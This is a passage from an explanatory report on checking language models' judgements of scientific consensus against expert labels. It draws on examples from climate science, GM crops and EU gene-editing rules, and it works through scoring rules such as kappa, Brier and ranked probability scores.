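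There are also doubts about whether Cooke's weights improve on equal weighting. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an early comparison of the two for judging the results by Cooke's own score, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Bamber and colleagues cite other comparisons in which Cooke's method still did better than equal weighting when analysts set the weights on some seed questions and tested them on others. These comparisons avoid reusing questions, but they still use Cooke's own measures of accuracy and informativeness.

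Related seed questions cause another problem. If several concern the same unusually warm year, one surprise can make several answers inaccurate. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that the usual test then rejects well-calibrated experts too often.

A single spread also doesn't show how well scientists understand the processes behind it. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* describes how the IPCC, in its 2021 report, separated sea-level projections based on processes it could model with medium confidence from a high-end projection that included low-confidence ones. The spread from Bamber and colleagues combines both kinds of process, so a tester can't tell how much of the 178 centimetres comes from the poorly understood ones.

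### Polls of specialists

A poll is cheaper than an elicitation and can cover more subjects. The *US Economic Experts Panel*, run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, and its European counterpart regularly poll more than 80 economists. Members respond to a statement on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

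One such record appears in *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015* (elidourado, 2015), which uses the panel's former name. Daron Acemoglu of MIT disagreed, with a confidence of 5, with the statement that the US Federal Reserve should wait until inflation was clearly rising before raising interest rates. He commented that very low rates could encourage the wrong kind of risk-taking.

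Recording a confidence rating with each vote separates opinions that a simple vote would merge. An economist who chooses "uncertain" with a confidence of 9 is sure that the question is open. One who chooses "agree" with a confidence of 2 leans towards agreement but doesn't trust that view much. But the panel has no seed questions, so nobody checks whether its more confident members are right more often.

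The wording of a statement affects what the votes mean. Since September 2022 the Clark Center has used only two words for the size of an effect. An effect is "measurable" if its direction is clear, and "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. This distinction could help with layered claims, since economists might all agree that a sugar tax measurably reduces obesity but disagree about whether the reduction is substantial.

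The Federal Reserve statement is harder to use because, like the demand about coal plants, it depends partly on values. The result is a good record of what economists recommend but a poor label for a factual part of a claim.

### Counting positions in the literature

When no panel or poll exists, a tester can count the papers that support each position. Kargupta and colleagues use such counts, with splits of 80:20 and 60:40, to tell consensus from disagreement. Language models make such counts possible on a large scale.

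Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists have argued for decades about why some do so at unusually high temperatures. The team found 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, 17,937 in all. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms. GPT-5 mini, given about 25 examples that specialists had prepared, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5.

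The model found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers. The most commonly supported were crystal vibrations (electron-phonon coupling), magnetic fluctuations, and strong interactions between electrons. Support differed between families of materials and shifted as physicists discovered new ones. Electron-phonon coupling dominated the early decades, but its share of support fell after the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s.

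A single total across all superconductors would therefore be misleading. Electron-phonon coupling is the textbook explanation for simple superconductors such as lead, but physicists dispute the mechanism in copper-based ones. A paper about lead adds to the total for electron-phonon coupling without bearing on that dispute. To avoid this problem, Cheng and colleagues analysed each family of materials separately.

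They also repeated the scoring on 50 random papers with reworded instructions, different settings and other models. The overall pattern changed little, and switching models made the largest difference. But all of these models came from OpenAI, so their scores could agree and still share the same errors. The team also notes that many of the results match established knowledge in the field. The study shows that a model can produce a stable and plausible map of the literature, but the team didn't compare the scores with a poll of physicists, so it doesn't show that the map matches what specialists believe.

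The choice of weights also affects the result. When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and to newer research techniques, support shifted from the textbook explanation of elemental superconductors towards alternatives. They suggest that weighting can reveal new interpretations that a plain count hides. But the shift could also be a product of the formula, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

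Counting papers also differs from counting people, because one productive laboratory can publish fifty papers and researchers rarely write papers to restate what everyone accepts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, or tell whether a citation supports a paper or criticises it. If a language model creates the labels, a tester may reward other models for making the same mistakes.

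Specialists had more control in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025). They selected 1,726 papers on experiments with high-temperature superconductors, and the project built questions and answers to test whether models understood this literature. This takes much more expert time, but the resulting standard doesn't depend on a model's reading.

### What a single label hides

Suppose two panels of ten experts each judge whether a statement is true. In the first, everyone gives it a 50 per cent chance. In the second, five experts say 95 per cent and five say 5 per cent. Both panels average 50 per cent, so someone who had to choose one label might call both "medium", even though the first panel is unsure and the second is split into two confident camps.

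Simple arithmetic can recover the difference if the individual answers survive. An expert who gives a probability *p* has an uncertainty of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 per cent. Averaging this over the panel gives the uncertainty within experts. The variance of their probabilities gives the disagreement between them:

| Panel | Average probability | Uncertainty within experts | Disagreement between experts | Total |
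|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two sure camps | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

The totals are equal, but disagreement accounts for none of the first and 81 per cent of the second. A model that answered "50 per cent" would match both panels, but if it added that experts were sharply divided, it would be right only about the second.

Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts whether recent ice loss was mostly due to natural variability or to outside causes such as human-made warming. For Greenland, 18 said that it was largely or entirely due to outside causes. For West Antarctica, seven favoured natural variability, seven favoured outside causes and eight gave them equal weight. The average view for West Antarctica was therefore about half and half, even though 14 of the 22 experts favoured one explanation over the other.

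Polls and elicitations can preserve such splits among experts if the organisers publish the individual answers, but IARC's labels don't. IARC's rules define consensus as broad agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", and the chair may poll the panel when consensus isn't apparent. But IARC doesn't release the working drafts, and only the final text represents the panel's view. A tester can use such labels to check the level of confidence a model gives, but usually can't use them to check whether the model is right to say that experts disagree.

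## Which parts of the climate and GM food claims are settled?

A tester can use these records to look up labels for the parts of the newspaper claim about climate change. A second claim, about genetically modified (GM) food, is harder to label because the main expert review on the topic used no fixed scale.

### The climate claim

The labels below come from the IPCC's latest report, the Sixth Assessment Report. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, covers the physical science. The last three rows, on economic damage, come from the IPCC's *Climate Change 2022*.

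| Part | Expert label |
|---|---|
| Humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None (stated as fact, "unequivocal") |
| Humans had caused 0.8 to 1.3 °C of warming by 2010–2019 | Likely |
| Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause 2.5 to 4 °C of warming | Likely, high confidence |
| The same doubling would cause 2 to 5 °C of warming | Very likely, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper |
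| Extreme heat has become more frequent and intense over most land since the 1950s | Virtually certain |
| Human-caused climate change is the main reason for this | High confidence |
| Human-caused climate change has contributed to more drought in some regions | Medium confidence |
| The share of tropical cyclones that are major has grown over four decades | Likely |
| The total number of tropical cyclones has changed over the long term | Low confidence |
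| Global economic damage generally rises non-linearly with warming | High confidence |
| Existing estimates of that damage don't provide a robust range | High confidence |
| The damage could be higher than earlier estimates | Low confidence |

The "likely" in the second row applies to the range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C, not to whether humans are responsible. Allan and colleagues' best estimate of human-caused warming is 1.07 °C, close to the 1.09 °C they give for total observed warming in 2011–2020, a period one year later. They estimate that the sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by no more than 0.1 °C in either direction, and the climate's own fluctuations by no more than 0.2 °C. A model that called humans "likely" responsible for global warming would be applying the label for the amount to the cause.

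The contribution of greenhouse gases is a separate part of the claim. It is likely that these gases alone caused 1.0 to 2.0 °C of warming, and that other human influences, mainly fine particles called aerosols, offset up to 0.8 °C of it. So the claim that greenhouse gases have caused 1.5 °C of warming is consistent with the measured warming of about 1.1 °C.

The two rows on doubling carbon dioxide concern climate sensitivity. The previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and no best estimate. Allan and colleagues halved the width of that range and gave a best estimate of 3 °C. They also gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, with a different confidence level at each end because they have better grounds for ruling out a sensitivity below 2 °C than one above 5 °C. "Sensitivity is at least 2 °C" and "sensitivity is at most 5 °C" are therefore separate parts that need separate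 labels.

The newspaper claim also predicts that the planet will be "three degrees hotter by 2100". The IPCC has no label for this, because the answer depends on future emissions. Allan and colleagues give these very likely ranges for average warming in 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900:

| Emissions | Warming |
|---|---|
| Very low | 1.0 to 1.8 °C |
| Intermediate | 2.1 to 3.5 °C |
| Very high | 3.3 to 5.7 °C |

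Three degrees of warming is too high for the first emissions path, plausible for the second and too low for the third. Allan and colleagues didn't assess how likely each path is, so a tester can use their work to label "three degrees if emissions are intermediate" but needs another source for the probability of intermediate emissions.

### Causes of past changes and the size of future harm

Attribution means working out what caused an observed change. Scientists usually do this in two steps, first showing that something changed and then explaining why. Both steps have strong confidence labels for extreme heat, but the first is in doubt for the total number of tropical cyclones, so there is no established trend to explain.

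In the claim "Climate change is making hurricanes worse", "worse" could refer to the number of storms, their strength or their rain. Allan and colleagues have low confidence in any long-term trend in the number of tropical cyclones, but they consider it likely that a larger share of them are now major. They have medium confidence that natural fluctuations alone can't explain that shift. Physics and studies of individual storms give them high confidence that human-caused climate change increases the heavy rain that cyclones bring, even though poor records make it hard to detect past trends worldwide. They also have high confidence that the most intense cyclones will have stronger winds as the planet warms. A model that treated hurricanes as a single contested topic would express too much doubt about the rain and the future winds.

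Allan and colleagues also show why confidence in the human contribution to regional changes is low. Their map of heat, heavy rain and drought uses a filled dot where agreement is limited and an empty dot where evidence is limited. A tester can use the dots to check whether a model is right to say that scientists disagree, because "low confidence" alone could mean either.

The size of future harm may be unsettled even where attribution is settled. To estimate the economic loss from a given amount of warming, researchers also have to estimate how people will adapt, how economies will grow and whether abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, will occur. The IPCC sorts the published estimates by whether researchers infer the damage statistically from past data, simulate the economy or combine earlier studies.

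Each approach has critics. In a passage that LSE quotes, IPCC authors list concerns that statistical studies measure how economies respond to weather rather than climate, and that they extrapolate beyond the temperatures in their data. Other concerns are that estimates neglect adaptation or change too much under different reasonable assumptions. A UK government annex on the economics of exceeding 1.5 °C of warming describes the damage as substantial "but with uncertain magnitude".

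### How can experts be sure that a question is unsettled?

The IPCC can have high confidence that nobody can give a robust range for economic damage because that statement is about the existing estimates, not the future economy. Reviewers don't need to know the true damage to see that the published estimates differ widely and come from methods that aren't comparable.

Suppose a windowless room has three clocks, showing two, five and nine o'clock. Anyone who looks at them can be certain that the clocks are not enough to determine the time, but will have little idea what time it is.

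Experts can still know something about a quantity they can't measure well. The IPCC has high confidence that economic damage will be lower at 1.5 °C of warming than at 3 °C or more, and that the damage varies greatly between regions.

The statement that damage rises "non-linearly" covers estimates in which damage rises faster than warming and others in which it rises more slowly, according to a footnote. The high confidence therefore doesn't apply to the claim that each extra degree will do more damage than the last, although many readers will take "non-linearly" to mean "faster and faster".

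In 2014, according to LSE, IPCC authors estimated that about 2 °C of further warming would cause a yearly loss of between 0.2 and 2 per cent of income, with medium evidence and medium agreement. They added that losses were more likely than not to exceed this range. By 2022 there were more estimates, some of them higher, and the authors gave no figure, so further research can make experts surer that a question is open.

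LSE's commentator, Bob Ward, welcomed this and called the current methods "simply not fit for purpose". He also cites the economist Nicholas Stern, who argues that the older figures were serious underestimates. The IPCC is more cautious and has only low confidence that the higher estimates mean damage could exceed earlier figures, again because the estimates are hard to compare and not robust. Reporting that "the IPCC found the damage will be worse than economists thought" therefore overstates its view, even though the IPCC did abandon the old range.

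A model that had learned only that climate economics is contested might give "low confidence" to all three statements about damage in the table, though that rating is correct for only one of them.

### The GM food claim

Here is a second layered claim, of a kind common in arguments about farming:

> Genetically modified food is safe to eat (1), the crops yield more (2), they don't harm the environment (3) and they need fewer chemicals (4), so Europe should stop treating them differently from other crops (5).

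The most thorough source for the first four parts is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A committee of 20 specialists reviewed two decades of research, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments from the public.

Farmers have widely adopted only two engineered traits. One, called Bt after the soil bacterium that supplied the genes, makes a plant produce a protein that kills certain insects. The other lets a crop survive a herbicide, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray the weeds around it. The committee declined to make sweeping statements about GM crops, partly because different traits probably have different effects.

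It also didn't use a scale like the IPCC's. The middle column below gives its findings, and the last column is an interpretation of them:

| Part | Finding | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| GM foods on sale are no riskier to eat than conventional ones | No difference found that points to a higher risk | Yes, for the foods reviewed |
| Bt maize and cotton lose less of their yield to insects | True where pests were damaging and insecticides couldn't practically control them | Yes, in those conditions |
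| GM traits have made US yields grow faster | No evidence of this in national data | No |
| GM crops cause environmental problems | No conclusive evidence of cause and effect | Partly |
| Bt maize and cotton need less insecticide | Farmers sprayed less | Yes |
| Herbicide-resistant crops need less herbicide | Use fell at first, but the falls generally didn't last | Yes, against the claim |
| Glyphosate can cause cancer in people | Expert bodies disagreed | No, as of 2016 |
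| Europe should treat GM crops like other crops | None | Not a purely factual question |

### Is the food safe?

The committee drew on several kinds of evidence about safety. GM food did not harm animals in feeding experiments, and the health of farm livestock didn't worsen after GM feed was introduced. The committee also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people eat little of it. Cancer patterns, for example, were similar in the two regions.

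Many feeding experiments were too small to detect modest effects, and the disease records have several sources of bias. But these methods have different weaknesses, so it is less likely that all of them missed the same large effect.

The committee found no sign that GM foods on the market are riskier than their conventional counterparts, but it added that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that careful study misses. So a model's answer that GM food is "proven completely safe" would go too far. An answer that "the long-term effects of GM food are not fully known" would be true, but it would spread doubt if it left out that the same applies to other new foods.

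The conclusion also covers only products that were on the market at the time, so it can't serve as a label for claims about a future crop, such as one with an altered vitamin content.

A poll provides a second label for the same part. The Pew Research Center (2015) found that 88 per cent of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered GM food safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of US adults, the largest gap on any issue in the survey. The association's members work in every field, so the result shows what scientists in general believed in 2015, rather than toxicologists in particular. The 88 per cent is the share who agreed, not the probability that GM food is safe.

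### Yield, wildlife and herbicides

The engineered traits on sale protect a harvest without raising the plant's maximum yield, so the findings on yield can seem to conflict. In experiments and farm surveys, Bt crops brought harvests closer to what the plants could produce without pests. But the National Academies found no sign in government data that US yields of maize, soybean and cotton grew faster after farmers switched to GM varieties.

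Even the yield gain from insect protection is hard to measure, because in some experiments the Bt and ordinary varieties also differed in other ways. In surveys, the farmers who chose Bt seed may already have been more productive. The committee reported that researchers disagreed about how much GM traits can add to yields compared with conventional breeding.

Finding no conclusive evidence that GM crops harm the environment is weaker than finding evidence that they do not. For example, monarch butterfly caterpillars eat milkweed, which glyphosate kills. By March 2016, studies had not shown that this loss of milkweed caused the butterflies' decline, but researchers had not agreed that glyphosate played no part. In contrast, farms with Bt crops tended to have a greater variety of insects than farms that used synthetic insecticides on similar crops.

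Part 4 of the claim, about "fewer chemicals", combines two results. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton, but reductions in herbicide use generally didn't last. In many places, weeds also evolved resistance to glyphosate. The committee warned against judging harm by the weight of herbicide used, because some herbicides are much more toxic than others, so even a lasting fall in weight would not have shown that the crops were better for health or the environment.

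The dispute over glyphosate is about the herbicide, which farmers also use on non-GM crops, not the altered genes. In 2015 IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" (Group 2A). The European Food Safety Authority then concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people. Canada's health agency found that exposure was not a health concern if people followed the label instructions.

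The agencies' conclusions differ partly because they asked different questions. IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the Canadian agency judged whether people's actual exposure was harmful, so both could be right. But the National Academies described the expert committees as disagreeing about the potential harm. A good answer would report this dispute without treating it as a reason to doubt the finding on GM food. The National Academies' account dates from 2016, so a tester should check each agency's current position before using it as a label.

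### What EU law now requires

The final part of the claim concerns regulation, which the EU has recently changed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which adds genetic material that breeders could also have introduced by crossing plants. The older, stricter GMO law still applies to plants that carry genes from a species they can't be crossed with, as Bt crops do.

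The regulation divides the newer plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once authorities verify this, the plants are exempt from GMO law, including its rules on food labels. All others are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label. Individual countries can also ban growing category 2 plants.

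According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, all these plants remain under the older GMO rules. The claim "Europe has deregulated gene-edited crops" is therefore partly true at best.

### Why no confidence label fits the regulatory part

Like the demand about coal plants, the demand about regulation depends partly on values, so it isn't simply a finding with less agreement behind it than food safety. Take the claim "gene-edited crops should face the same rules as conventional crops, because they are no riskier." It has a factual part and a value part:

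| Part | Kind | Possible expert label |
|---|---|---|
| A gene-edited plant is about as risky as a conventional one if its changes could have come from conventional breeding | Factual | A finding from a risk assessment |
| Rules should differ only where risks to health or the environment differ | Value | None |

Two people, say Maria and Tom, might oppose the claim for different reasons. Maria accepts that the plants are equally safe, but she objects to patented seeds and wants to know which foods come from them. Tom agrees that only risk should matter, but he suspects that gene editing causes changes nobody has checked for. Better safety research might change Tom's mind, but not Maria's. A poll would count them both as "against", and a label such as "medium agreement" would hide the difference between their objections.

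Pew found a similar pattern among real shoppers. 35 per cent of Americans who considered GM food unsafe always checked whether products were genetically modified, but so did 9 per cent of those who considered it safe. The survey didn't establish why the second group checked, but fear of harm is unlikely to be the reason.

The National Academies also note that technical assessments alone can't answer every policy question about GM crops, and that conclusions often depend on how people weigh different values. They recommend a particular kind of regulation, which a tester can record as advice but not as a confidence label.

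Evidence can still bear on the value part of a claim. Economists could estimate whether compulsory labels would raise food prices, for example, but how large an increase would be worth paying for the information is a value judgment.

### Regulating by product or by process

The EU debate reflects an older one about whether rules should depend on a new plant's traits (the product) or on how breeders made it (the process).

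The National Academies favor regulating crops by product. They argue that risk depends on a plant's characteristics, and that the size of the genetic change is a poor guide to it. In their example, a breeder can produce a herbicide-resistant crop by editing the DNA directly, or by exposing thousands of plants to radiation or chemicals and picking out the few with the right mutation. The resulting crops would appear to have similar risks and benefits, but regulators class only the first as genetically engineered.

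Process rules can also be hard to enforce. The EU regulation cites a finding by European laboratories that when plants have identical DNA, no test can show which breeding method produced them. Definitions based on technique also go out of date as techniques change. Product rules aren't always more lenient, since a conventional plant with a risky new trait would face checks too. Canada already regulates new plants by their novelty and potential for harm, whatever the breeding method.

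The case for regulating by process is that regulators know the method from the first day, while a rare or slow effect on health may take years to appear. If people have little experience with a method, it may be sensible to require checks before anyone can point to a specific danger. EU lawmakers use a version of this argument to keep the stricter rules for plants with genes from unrelated species, because such genes might carry their own risks.

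Other arguments for process rules don't depend on safety. Some people care how their food is made, just as others care whether hens live in cages, and they can't choose accordingly if the method isn't recorded. Farmers may also want to avoid depending on patented plants. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) included the complaint that Parliament had failed to protect "farmers, consumers and breeders" by adopting the regulation.

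The new EU rules use both approaches. A European Parliament statement in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by "how they were made". Yet category 1 seeds must carry an identifying label, so that growers can avoid them and consumers keep their trust in the food supply. Organic farmers cannot use them until the EU has considered further whether they fit organic principles. The lawmakers kept these restrictions even though they consider category 1 plants comparable in risk to conventional ones.

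Herbicide tolerance is another exception. A plant that breeders make herbicide-tolerant with the new techniques can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. The lawmakers acknowledge that such crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". A conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance doesn't need a GMO authorisation, so those risks alone can't explain the different treatment. The lawmakers also cite the EU's aim of reducing pesticide use.

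## How is a model's judgement scored against the experts'?

To compare a model with the experts, a tester needs a rule that turns ratings and expert labels into a score. Several rules are in use, and they can rank the same models differently because each ignores something. The simpler ones need only the level that the model chose. Here is an invented test of ten statements:

| Expert label | Statements | Model's ratings |
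|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | medium |
| Medium | 3 | medium, high, high |
| High | 4 | high, high, high, very high |
| Very high | 2 | high, very high |

### Accuracy and the commonest label

Accuracy is the share of statements for which the model chose exactly the experts' level:

accuracy = exact matches ÷ number of statements

The model matched five of the ten labels, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. Picking one of the four levels at random would score 25 per cent on average. But four of the ten labels are "high", so a program that always answered "high" would score 40 per cent, matching only one label fewer than the model.

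The most common label matters even more in some published tests. Koneru and colleagues used 770 claims from the U.S. National Climate Assessment, 53.9 per cent of which are labelled "high". Given only the claims, the model Mistral-7B scored 52.9 per cent, slightly less than it would have by always answering "high". The 300 statements that Lacombe and colleagues used are more evenly spread: 50 low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. Giving the same answer every time would score at most 33.3 per cent on them. An accuracy of 45 per cent would therefore be modestly better than the best constant answer on this test, but worse than it on Koneru and colleagues' test.

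Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, dealt with uneven labels by treating another score, macro-F1, as more important than accuracy. It starts with two shares for each level. Precision is the share of the model's "high" ratings, say, that match the experts. Recall is the share of the experts' "high" statements that the model rated "high". The two combine into one number:

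F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the levels. On the National Climate Assessment claims, always answering "high" gives an F1 of 0.70 for "high" and 0 for the other three levels, so macro-F1 is only 0.18. The drawback is that rare levels count as much as common ones, so the 13 claims out of 770 labelled "low" would determine a quarter of the score.

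Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of an error, so rating a "low" statement "very high" lowers the score by the same amount as rating it "medium". Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. With 300 statements, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

### Agreement beyond chance

Kappa measures how far a model's agreement with the experts exceeds the agreement expected by chance:

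kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, the usual version, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each level (*Evaluation of Text Generation*, 2020). In the ten-statement test, the experts' shares from "low" to "very high" are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the model's are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying the two shares for each level and adding the products gives a chance agreement of 0.34. The observed agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.24.

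*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* reports values of "Cohen's kappa" for the ClimateX test that Lacombe and colleagues created, but it fixes chance agreement at 25 per cent. An accuracy of 48.7 per cent thus gives (0.487 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.316. That chance figure is correct for a guesser that uses all four levels equally often, but a model that prefers the common levels will match more labels by luck. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* makes this point about human raters, whose chance agreement depends on the number of categories and how often they use each one.

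A model that answered "medium" to all 300 statements without judging any of them would have a kappa of 0.11 if chance agreement were fixed at 25 per cent, and 0 under the usual formula.

The choice also affects real results. Lacombe and colleagues published GPT-4's precision and recall at each level for a run with four worked examples in the prompt. These figures imply that GPT-4 answered "low" 6 times, "medium" 131 times, "high" 139 times and "very high" 24 times, so chance agreement was 31.7 per cent. Its accuracy of 47 per cent gives a kappa of 0.22 by the usual formula, or 0.29 if chance agreement is fixed at 25 per cent. For the model with 48.7 per cent accuracy, the usual kappa would be at least 0.23, because chance agreement on these labels can't exceed one third.

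With chance agreement fixed at 25 per cent, kappa is accuracy on a different scale and ranks models in the same order. The published values can be compared with each other, but not with kappas from studies that use the usual formula.

Ordinary kappa also ignores the size of an error. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) lists quadratic-weighted kappa among the recommended measures for ordered categories. It penalises each error by the square of its size, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

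### Bias and slope

To measure the direction of a model's errors, Lacombe and colleagues numbered the levels: 0 for low, 1 for medium, 2 for high and 3 for very high. Bias is then the average difference:

bias = average of (model's level − experts' level)

In the ten-statement test, the model rated four statements one level too high and one statement one level too low, so its bias is (4 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.3 levels.

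The slope is the number of levels by which the model's rating rises, on average, when the experts' rating rises by one. If *x* is the experts' level for a statement and *y* is the model's:

slope = sum of (*x* − average *x*)(*y* − average *y*) ÷ sum of (*x* − average *x*)²

For the ten statements, the slope is 4.0 ÷ 8.1 = 0.49. A perfect model has a slope of 1. A model that answers at random or always gives the same answer has a slope of about 0.

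Lacombe and colleagues averaged the model's ratings for each expert label before calculating either score, so that each level would count equally. GPT-4's averages, in the run with worked examples, were:

| Expert label | Experts' level | GPT-4's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | +1.06 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | +0.41 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | −0.12 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | −1.02 |

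The bias is only +0.08, because the errors at the two ends nearly cancel out. The slope of 0.32 reveals the problem.

GPT-4's averages suggest that it had trouble telling the levels apart more than that it was generally too confident. Lacombe and colleagues say that the models overestimate confidence in "low" and "medium" statements, but the +1.06 in the top row doesn't by itself show overconfidence about weakly supported findings. The scale has no level below "low", so a model can only be wrong about a "low" statement by rating it too high. A random guesser would average 1.5 for every label, overrating the "low" statements by 1.5 levels and underrating the "very high" ones by as much. GPT-4's averages follow a milder version of this pattern.

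Bias and slope both depend on averages, so they miss errors that cancel out within a level. If a model rated half of the "medium" statements "low" and the other half "high", both scores would be the same as if it had rated all of them correctly. The slope also pools statements on different subjects, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes the parts of one layered claim.

### The Brier score

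A model reveals more by giving a probability for each consensus level than by picking one level. These probabilities predict the expert label, not whether the statement is true.

The Brier score compares the forecast with what the experts chose:

Brier score = sum over the levels of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to a level, and *y* is 1 for the expert label and 0 for every other level. Lower scores are better.

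Suppose the expert label is "medium" and two models make these forecasts:

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Far forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The near forecast scores 0.1² + (0.2 − 1)² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.94. The far forecast has the same numbers in a different order, so it also scores 0.94, even though it puts the most weight on a level two steps from the label. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that the Brier score treats the categories as interchangeable. The logarithmic score, another common choice, has the same limitation because it uses only the probability given to the correct level, which is 0.2 in both forecasts.

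The Brier score's main advantage is that a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. Statisticians call such a score proper, which *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) defines as one whose expected value is best when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Suppose a model has good reason to think the label has a 60 per cent chance of being "high" and a 40 per cent chance of being "medium". If it reports those probabilities, its expected Brier score is 0.48. If it claims to be certain of "high", it can expect a worse score of 0.80. Both forecasts would have the same accuracy, since both favour "high".

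Like accuracy, a Brier score means little without a baseline. With four levels, it runs from 0 to 2, and a model that gives every level a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The near and far forecasts both score worse than that.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually count only the "yes" term of the Brier score, so a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used this baseline in a test where models read experimental results and judged whether biological hypotheses were true, as half of them were. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one the higher probability about three times in four. Yet neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were generally too low. A model can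 therefore score poorly even if it is good at telling which statements have more support, so a tester should also report a measure of ranking.

When the expert label is a probability, the tester can square the difference between it and the model's probability. If experts give a certain rise in sea level a 5 per cent chance and a model gives it 20 per cent, the result is 0.15² = 0.0225.

### The ranked probability score

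The ranked probability score takes account of the order of the levels. It uses cumulative probabilities, which are the chances that the label is at or below each level:

ranked probability score = sum over every level except the top one of (*P* − *Y*)²

*P* is the model's cumulative probability. *Y* is 1 if the expert label is at or below that level, and 0 if it is higher. The top level drops out because its cumulative probability is always 1. For the two forecasts above, with the label "medium":

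| | Low | Medium or lower | High or lower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Near forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Far forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The near forecast scores 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.54, and the far forecast scores 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.75. The difference comes entirely from the "high or lower" column, where the far forecast gives only a 50 per cent chance although the label is "medium".

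Koneru and colleagues used this formula. Galdran divides the result by the number of levels minus one, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. With four levels the divisor is 3, which turns 0.54 and 0.75 into 0.18 and 0.25, but with five levels it is 4. A tester should therefore check which formula a paper used, and with how many levels, before comparing scores.

A useful baseline is a model that ignores the statements and forecasts the overall share of each label every time. On the National Climate Assessment claims, this baseline would score 0.37 on average by the undivided formula. A model that scores higher than 0.37 does worse than the baseline.

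According to *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), the ranked probability score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, so only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. But Galdran points out that the ranked probability score also favours symmetrical forecasts. When the middle of three levels is correct and the score is divided by two (the number of levels minus one), a forecast of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) gets 0.09, while (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) gets a worse 0.1025 despite giving the correct level more probability.

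Galdran's alternative averages the absolute differences instead of their squares, then squares the result. This reverses the ranking of those two forecasts and penalises distant errors more heavily. In tests on medical images, it was slightly better than the ordinary version at picking out bad predictions.

The alternative is not a proper score, although Galdran counts it as one. Suppose the three levels have true probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 per cent. A model that reports these probabilities has an expected score of 0.232, while a model that puts 100 per cent on the middle level scores 0.200, which is better because lower scores are better. The alternative would therefore reward a model for reporting certainty in the middle level even when it assigns most of the probability to the extremes. For testing confidence, the ordinary ranked probability score is the safer choice.

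### Are the steps between levels equal?

Numbering the levels from 0 to 3 assumes that "medium" is as far above "low" as "very high" is above "high". The IPCC's guidance orders the levels but gives no distances between them. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) argues that any fixed distances are illegitimate on such a scale because it gives only an order.

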